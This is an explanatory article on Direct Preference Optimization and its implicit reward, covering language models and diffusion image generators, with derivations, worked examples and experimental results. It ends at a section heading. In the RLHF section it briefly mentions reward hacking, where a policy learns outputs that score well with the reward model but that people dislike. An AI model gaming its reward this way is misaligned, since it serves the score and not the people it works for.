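# Implicit Reward Estimation in Direct Preference Optimization, from Language Models to Image Generators

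## How are language and image models trained on people's preferences?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network to score outputs, then train the generator to produce outputs that score highly. DPO instead calculates a score, called the implicit reward, by comparing the generator with a frozen reference copy. An output scores highly if the generator makes it more probable than the copy does. This calculation is simple for a language model, but a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion, gives no exact probability for an image,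 so researchers have to estimate the implicit reward. The estimate matters in practice because the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied a diffusion version of DPO to their large base models, as Liu, Shao and colleagues report in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).

Pre-training only teaches a model to imitate its data, which contain much that users don't want, so models are then trained on people's preferences. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes without making them. Image generators also produce unwanted results, and *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong object counts and distorted or duplicated limbs among the usual faults.

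### The probability of an answer and of an image

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $c$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(y_i \mid c,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

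The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the usual name for the model in training when viewed as a probability distribution over outputs. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer with three tokens of probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product over a few hundred tokens is very small. A single pass of the network over a finished text gives the exact result, even if a person or another model wrote the text.

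Diffusion models work differently. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave them the form that most later work builds on. Training corrupts real images with noise, and a network learns to undo the damage. The corrupting half, or forward process, involves no learning. It mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

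The timestep $t$ runs from 1 to $T$ (Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$), and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 along the way, so that $x_T$ is practically pure noise. The reverse process goes back one small step at a time. Each step draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian whose centre $\mu_\theta$ a neural network with weights $\theta$ computes:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\; \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

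The original models took no prompt, but a text-to-image model also takes the prompt $c$ as input to the network. To make a picture, the system samples pure noise and applies this step repeatedly until it reaches $x_0$. The sequence of noisy images is called a trajectory.

The probability density of one trajectory is easy to compute: it is a product over steps, much as an answer's probability is a product over tokens. But a user sees only the finished image, and endlessly many trajectories end in the same one. To get the probability of the image, $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, one has to integrate the density of a whole trajectory, written $p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)$, over every possible value of the noisy images $x_1$ to $x_T$. The integral ranges over a thousand noisy images, each as large as the finished one. Nobody can evaluate it exactly for a realistic model. Xu and colleagues gave this as the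 reason why the RLHF recipe for language models, which updates the model through the likelihood of a whole output, does not carry over to latent diffusion models. The obstacle lies in the way of generating and has little to do with pictures as such. As Lamba, Ravish and colleagues note in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2026), language models that fill in masked tokens in parallel often have to make do with a bound or a random estimate too.

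Ho and colleagues trained their network on such a bound. Take a real image, noise it with the forward process, and compare how probable the reverse process makes the resulting trajectory with how probable the forward process made it. The average logarithm of that ratio can never exceed the log-likelihood of the image, so raising it pushes up a floor under the quantity one would like to maximise. Because every step is Gaussian, the bound splits into one term per timestep, and almost every term reduces to a squared difference between the noise that went in and the noise the network predicts, times a weight that depends on the timestep. Ho and colleagues then dropped the weights, which leaves the standard denoising loss:

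$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\, c,\, t,\, \epsilon}\Big[\, \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \big\|^2 \,\Big]$$

Training picks an image and a random timestep, adds noise, has the network predict the noise, and squares the error. Dropping the loss weights improved the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, lower being better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. The bound on the likelihood got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. So the loss that image models minimise in practice is a reweighted version of a bound on the log-likelihood. Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity from noise towards data. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues,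 2026) compares the two approaches.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. The preferred output is the winner, $y_w$, and the other is the loser, $y_l$. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the choices come about. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every output has a reward $r(c, y)$, a single number, and that the chance of a preference depends on the difference between two rewards:

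$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, y_w) - r(c, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal rewards are each predicted to win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Adding 10 to the reward of every output for one prompt changes none of these predictions, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known problem of under-specification, but it also makes their method possible.

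Some annotators rank more than two outputs at once. Xu and colleagues had their annotators rank four to nine images per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, up to $k(k-1)/2$ of them for $k$ images.

### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue training a pre-trained model, with its ordinary loss, on examples of the behaviour they want. This is the least demanding stage because it needs only one model in memory, requires no sampling, and is tuned like any other supervised training. The resulting model usually serves as both the starting point of the policy and, in a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

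The second stage produces the reward model. The SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, people choose between them, and a separate network $r_\phi$ learns to predict the choices by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(c, y_w) - r_\phi(c, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to what people chose. For text, $r_\phi$ is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, so it is about as large as the policy. Sampling happens once, before training. Judging the samples takes more work. Xu and colleagues needed two months of annotation to cover 8,878 prompts. Their reward model also overfitted quickly, so they had to freeze some of its layers and search systematically over learning rates and batch sizes.

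Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The policy now learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty holds it near the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\, r_\phi(c, y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from outputs like those of the reference model and may be badly wrong about others. Without it, the policy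 can learn to produce outputs that score well but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. It can also end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

An answer consists of discrete tokens, so no gradient can flow from the score back through the text into the policy. This stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, the penalty is subtracted, and PPO updates the policy to make answers that scored well more likely. The policy must keep generating new answers, token by token, throughout training. The reference model and the reward model also have to run during training, and PPO normally adds a value network that predicts how well an unfinished answer will score. Liu and colleagues call PPO "notoriously difficult to tune", and Rafailov and colleagues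 describe the whole procedure as complex and often unstable.

Image generators need a modified third stage because the likelihood of an image isn't available. One family of methods treats each denoising step as a separate action of the policy and gives a single reward when the image is finished. Xu and colleagues instead pass a gradient from the scorer into the generator, which is possible because pixels are continuous. Their method runs the denoising to a randomly chosen late step (between 30 and 40, out of 40), predicts the finished image from that step, and adjusts the generator to raise the image's score. They avoid the early steps because the predicted images all score low up to about step 15, and the good ones become clearly distinguishable only around step 30.

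### Preference data and scorers for images

Much of the evidence on DPO for images rests on one public dataset, Pick-a-Pic, and a few explicit reward models. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web application where anyone could type a prompt and receive two images. The user picked one or declared a tie, and the application replaced the rejected image with a new one for the next comparison. The version used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users; a later release has more than a million. The images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned relative of Stable Diffusion), and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the data to fit separate rewards to the 631 users with the most comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry reward, by contrast, averages over people with different tastes.

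One weakness of Pick-a-Pic is that a small share of its prompts accounts for many of its examples. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that 34.9% of the examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times, though these are only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues knew of the repetition and gave frequent prompts less weight when they trained their own scorer on the data.

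That scorer, PickScore, starts from CLIP, a network that turns texts and images into vectors in a common space. The score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, multiplied by a learned scale. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and counts a tie as half a win for each image. Two other scorers came out at about the same time. *Human Preference Score* (2023) introduced the scorer of the same name (HPS), and Xu and colleagues introduced ImageReward, a reward model that starts from BLIP, a different vision-language network. Kirstain and colleagues compared all three on held-out Pick-a-Pic pairs.

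| Scorer | Who made the choices | Number of choices | Starting network | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Users of the web application | 583,747 | CLIP | 70.5% |
| HPS | Discord users | about 25,000 | CLIP | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 136,892 | BLIP | 61.1% |

The measure behind these percentages gives half a point when either the user or the scorer, but not both, calls a tie, which raises the expected score for random guessing to 56.8%. PickScore also has an advantage because it learned from users of the same application. Kirstain et al. call its performance superhuman because human judges reached 68.0%, but those judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues and had not written the prompts. The test set also has only 500 pairs, which gives an error of about two percentage points, so PickScore's lead over humans could be due to chance.

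Accuracies near 100% should not be expected, because annotators often disagree. In Xu and colleagues' data, annotators agreed with one another on 65.3% of pairs, and ImageReward reached 65.1% accuracy on its own test set. Agreement depends heavily on which images are compared. In Wu and colleagues' test data, annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its successor, 2.0, but 93.1% of the time when comparing images from 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE. Accuracy on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another.

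Researchers also use these scorers to evaluate finished systems automatically, and the evidence for PickScore is stronger here. Kirstain and colleagues had people compare nine models on 100 captions. PickScore's win ratios correlated with the human ones at 0.917, while those from FID correlated at −0.900. However, HPS puts more weight on aesthetic quality than on the match between image and prompt, and PickScore sometimes scores a prettier image above a more faithful one. The earlier scorers are also dated, since they learned mostly from images made by Stable Diffusion and its variants, as Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *HPSv3*. They trained a successor on 1.17 million comparisons that also cover newer generators and real photographs.

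An explicit reward model for images can be quick to train once people's choices have been collected. PickScore, for example, took less than an hour on eight GPUs. In RLHF, collecting the choices and running the reinforcement learning afterward take more work. The choices reach the policy only through the reward model, so the reward model's errors affect the policy too. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether training could skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs.

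## How does DPO turn a language model into its own reward model?

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the best policy under a given reward. If the policy can be any probability distribution, a short formula gives the best one exactly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to start from a policy and work out the reward for which that policy is the best. They then fit this reward to people's choices with the usual reward-model loss. The trained network is already the finished policy, so no reinforcement learning is needed.

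### The best policy for a known reward

Take one prompt $c$ and suppose that every answer $y$ has a known reward $r(c, y)$. The last stage of RLHF maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so both terms fit inside one expectation:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(c, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)} \right]$$

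Since $r$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\, \exp\big(r(c, y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to one over all answers. They don't, but dividing them by their sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function $Z(c)$, and the division produces a new distribution $\pi^*$:

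$$Z(c) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\, \exp\big(r(c, y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\, \exp\big(r(c, y)/\beta\big)$$

Written with $\pi^*$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(c) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big].$$

The term with $Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

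A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 1.733$, and dividing each entry by this sum gives the optimal policy. Its expected reward is 0.742 and its divergence from the reference model is 0.192, so its score on the objective is 0.550, which equals $\log Z$. Leaving the reference model unchanged would score 0.300. A policy that always gave answer A would get the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.693, for a score of 0.307.

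With a $\beta$ of 5, the optimal policy stays close to the reference model, giving the three answers probabilities of 0.568, 0.279 and 0.152. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, answer A takes 99.6% of the probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect.

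The formula is older than DPO. Korbak and colleagues gave it for language models a year earlier and interpreted it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used it to train simulated characters, replacing the reward with the advantage of an action (how much better it turns out than the average). *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) traces the derivation to work by Peters and Schaal in 2007. All of these works start with a reward and derive the policy from it.

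Going in that direction is hard for a language model because $Z(c)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Peng and colleagues avoided the sum by training a network on sampled actions, each weighted by its exponentiated advantage. PPO also avoids it by improving the policy in small steps.

### From the policy back to the reward

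Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved it for the reward:

$$r(c, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The first term is easy to compute for a language model. The second still contains the intractable sum, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, and both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt. The term with $Z$ therefore cancels:

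$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid c) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid c)} \right)$$

Now the chance of each human choice depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model. Nobody has the optimal policy, so Rafailov and colleagues put the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjust its weights until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. The score that the network gives an answer is its implicit reward,

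$$\hat r_\theta(c, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)},$$

and the DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(c, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(c, y_l) \big) \Big]$$

This is the loss for training an explicit reward model, with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two answers. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. The same constant factor appears in the numerator and denominator of each choice's probability, so it cancels.

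In the three-answer example, the loss finds the optimal policy without computing $Z$. Suppose people choose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C equally often, as their rewards predict. To match these rates, the implicit rewards of A and B must differ by 1, and so must those of B and C. A must then be 4.53 times as probable as B, and B 4.08 times as probable as C. The only distribution with these ratios that sums to one is 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. A language model's output probabilities always sum to one, so they need no separate normalisation step.

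DPO introduced this inversion for language models, and a similar idea appeared in robotics at the same time. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) use Q-functions, which estimate the total future reward of an action. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so they compute the reward from the Q-function and fit that reward to preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. They report that their method reduces to DPO when a task consists of a single action. They credit the mapping between Q-functions and rewards to earlier work on imitation learning.

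### What the computation involves

For each preference pair, the software needs the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under both the policy and the reference model. It subtracts the reference values, multiplies by $\beta$ and applies the logistic loss. Rafailov and colleagues implement this in fewer than ten lines of code. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its values once, before training. DPO samples no new text during training and needs neither a reward model nor a value network.

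Suppose the policy makes the winner $e^5$ (about 150) times as probable as the reference model does, and the loser less probable by the same factor. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. These rewards give the human choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.313. Over an answer of 200 tokens, a factor of 150 requires an average change of only about 2.5% in each token's probability.

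Dividing by the reference probability matters because the raw probability of a text depends heavily on its length and on how common its wording is. A short, conventional answer can be more probable than a better long one. Some other methods from 2023, such as SLiC-HF, still compare raw probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF as raising the winner's log-probability above the loser's until the gap reaches a fixed margin. SLiC-HF also trains on a good answer with the ordinary loss to keep the model from drifting. Its loss doesn't include a reference model, so the log-probabilities in it are not rewards for the KL-penalised objective.

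Developers often reuse public preference data, so the SFT model that wrote the answers is not always available as a reference. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the winning answers and use that model as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

### Rewards that differ by a constant

In the example, the original rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the implicit rewards are 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. Each implicit reward is lower than the original by $\beta \log Z = 0.550$, so the differences between answers are unchanged. An implicit reward is positive only when the policy makes an answer more probable than it was under the reference model. Answer B has an original reward of 0 but a negative implicit reward, because the optimal policy makes it less probable.

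Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(c, y) = r(c, y) + f(c)$$

This sorts all reward functions into equivalence classes. The rewards (1, 0, −1), (11, 10, 9) and (0.450, −0.550, −1.550) belong to the same class. Two lemmas show why the choice of reward within a class does not affect training.

- **Lemma 1:** equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. The added $f(c)$ cancels in the difference between two answers.
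- **Lemma 2:** equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The added $f(c)$ multiplies every term $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ by $\exp(f(c)/\beta)$, and dividing by $Z$ removes that factor.

Comparisons therefore cannot single out one reward function in a class, but this doesn't matter because RLHF would produce the same policy from any of them.

Their Theorem 1 adds that DPO can reach every class. If $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, each class contains a reward of the form

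$$r(c, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof takes any reward in the class, finds its optimal policy, and subtracts $\beta \log Z(c)$. The subtraction changes the reward only by a function of the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and the inverted formula shows that it has the required form. Restricting the reward to log-ratios therefore rules out no pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. The condition on the reference model is mild, since the softmax at the end of a language model gives every token some probability.

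Each class contains only one such reward. If two rewards of this form differed by $f(c)$, one policy would equal the other multiplied by $\exp(f(c)/\beta)$. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so the factor must be 1 and $f(c)$ must be zero. A freely trained reward has no such constraint. Hejna and Sadigh found that the rewards in their method could keep growing without changing any predicted preference, so they had to add a regularisation term to prevent this.

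The relation also holds in the other direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy is always the optimum of its own implicit reward, provided that it gives zero probability to every answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(\hat r_\theta/\beta)$ gives back $\pi_\theta$, and $Z$ equals 1. This is true throughout training, even before the policy has learned anything useful. It explains the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Changing the implicit reward also changes the policy, so no later stage is needed to update it.

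Theorem 1 concerns probability distributions over whole answers and doesn't establish what a particular network can represent. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a version for models that write one token at a time, as real language models do, by splitting the reward of an answer into a sum over its prefixes.

### What DPO estimates

DPO estimates the reward behind people's choices. Developers cannot observe this reward directly, only which answers people chose, so they use maximum-likelihood estimation to find the reward that makes those choices most probable. RLHF fits its explicit reward model the same way, but its candidates are the functions that a separate scoring network can express, whereas DPO's are the log-ratios $\hat r_\theta$, one for each setting of the policy's weights.

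Since a language model's log-ratios are exact, the only uncertainty is about whether $\hat r_\theta$ matches what people want.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF and DPO should produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum the network can reach. RLHF trains a separate reward model first, but both methods then choose from the same set of rewards, and describing that set differently doesn't change which reward has the highest likelihood.

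A network with a limited number of weights cannot express every reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in general. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ for the set of implicit rewards the network can express, and $n_{c,y,y'}$ for the number of times the data compare answers $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $c$. With enough data for the observed choices to match their true probabilities, DPO finds

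$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_\beta} \sum_{c,\, y,\, y'} n_{c,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big( P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid c) \,\Big\|\, P_{r}(y \succ y' \mid c) \Big).$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between two predictions of which response wins a comparison. DPO thus picks the expressible reward whose predictions are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If $r^*$ is expressible, DPO recovers it up to a constant for each prompt, and the policy is the one RLHF is meant to produce. If $r^*$ is not expressible, the result depends on which pairs are in the data, and DPO and RLHF can give different results.

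### What a training step changes

The gradient of the loss shows how a preference pair changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(c, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(c, y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid c) \big) \Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the difference in the last bracket raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The weight in front is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the loser is preferred to the winner.

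At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the winner's implicit reward is 3 above the loser's, the weight drops to 0.05 and the pair has almost no further effect. If the loser is ahead by 3 instead, the weight is 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks contrary to their labels. Annotators will have mislabelled some of these pairs, and the formula does not distinguish them from correctly labelled ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the weight is the same for every token of an answer. A single wrong number in an otherwise good answer therefore gets the same weight as the correct tokens around it.

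The reference model is frozen, so its gradient is zero and it affects the update only through the weight. The weight is the only thing that stops the policy from moving further and further from the reference model to widen a gap that is already large enough.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested a method called unlikelihood, which raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's without this weight. On summarisation, its output broke down into the word "when" repeated over and over. A log-probability can fall without limit, so the model can keep reducing the loser's part of the loss by producing incoherent text. Because of this failure, the researchers left unlikelihood out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

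### The experiments of 2023

The original experiments covered three tasks and used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work.

The cleanest test used IMDb film reviews. GPT-2-large received the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A ready-made sentiment classifier replaced human judges, so the true reward was known. For each of 25,000 openings, the researchers sampled four continuations and formed all six possible pairs, with the more positive text as the winner. They then trained DPO, PPO and the other methods in 22 runs with different penalty strengths. Every 100 steps, they measured both the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model, because a method can increase its reward by drifting further from that model.

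DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received its rewards directly from the classifier. That version had the same objective as DPO and no reward-model errors, so its lower score must come from the difficulty of the reinforcement learning itself. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the constant $\beta \log Z(c)$ makes PPO's gradient estimates noisy when it is left in the reward, even though it doesn't change the best policy. PPO uses a learned value network to remove the constant, but that network is hard to train well. In DPO the constant cancels. The setting was favourable in one respect, since the classifier always chose the more positive text, whereas human judges are inconsistent.

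The other two tasks used real human preferences, with GPT-4 as the main judge. For summarisation, the researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and compared its summaries with human-written ones. They barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's performance sometimes fell to the level of the untrained model, while DPO's fell much less.

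A gap of four points is small, and GPT-4's judgments depended on how the researchers phrased the question. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's only 47% of the time when asked which was better, but 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. The researchers used the concision prompt for their main results because it agreed better with human judgments overall. Their human study is stronger evidence, with people preferring DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 responses. On this comparison, people agreed with one another only 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4.

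The policies had been trained on Reddit posts, so the researchers tested them on unfamiliar text by having them summarize news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. GPT-4 again compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

| Sampling temperature | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

DPO kept its lead even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels. Both policies lost most of their comparisons, so the result shows that DPO handled the change better than PPO, but not that it summarised news well.

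The dialogue experiment provides less evidence about PPO. It trained Pythia-2.8B on the 170,000 conversations in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers. The only available PPO model did no better than base Pythia-2.8B with any prompt or temperature tried. The experiment therefore compared DPO with a substitute that takes much more computation, which samples 128 answers to each question and keeps the one an explicit reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better while generating only one answer.

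Later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source studies in which methods that, like DPO, learn only from a fixed set of preference pairs consistently do worse than methods that train a reward model and then generate new answers during training.

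## When does DPO reach the same result as a separate reward model?

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy if four conditions hold: people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can express the optimum, the preference pairs cover the outputs that matter, and training fits those pairs exactly. Some departures from these conditions harm both methods equally, but others harm DPO more. This is because DPO uses one network as both reward and policy, so an error in the reward immediately changes the model's outputs.

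### Preferences that Bradley-Terry handles badly

Bradley-Terry gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To predict these rates, A's reward would have to exceed B's by 0.69, B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and C's would have to exceed A's, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and leaves the policy the same as the reference model. Swamy and colleagues note that differences among raters often produce such cycles. A separate reward model fails in the same way, so cycles are no reason to choose RLHF over DPO.

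Near-unanimous preferences are a different case, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised as an objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers the winner, and $g$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the pair's loss is $-\log \sigma(g)$, which shrinks with every increase in $g$ and has no minimum. The table shows the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's needed to reach a given loss, if the policy starts with both equally probable.

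| Loss | Reward gap $g$ | Ratio with β = 0.1 | Ratio with β = 1 | Ratio with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 6 × 10⁹ | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 10²⁰ | 99.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 10³⁰ | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 10⁴⁰ | 10,000 | 6.3 |

A larger $\beta$ reduces the ratio needed for a given loss, but the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. With enough training, the loser's probability relative to the winner's goes to zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this problem as overfitting to the preference data while ignoring the KL penalty.

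People seldom agree unanimously, but a dataset can make it look as if they do. If each pair appears only once, with one label, the observed preference is 100% even where only 60% of people would agree with that label.

An explicit reward model would also keep widening the gap if its training continued. But developers eventually stop training it, and its fixed rewards then limit how strongly RLHF's optimal policy favours the winner. If the model scores the winner 3 above the loser and $\beta$ is 1, that policy multiplies the winner's probability relative to the loser's by about 20. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which shares several authors with the paper that raised the original objection, therefore describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes. Stopping DPO early also limits the ratio, as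 does IPO, a related loss with a fixed target for the gap.

### A policy that cannot express the optimum

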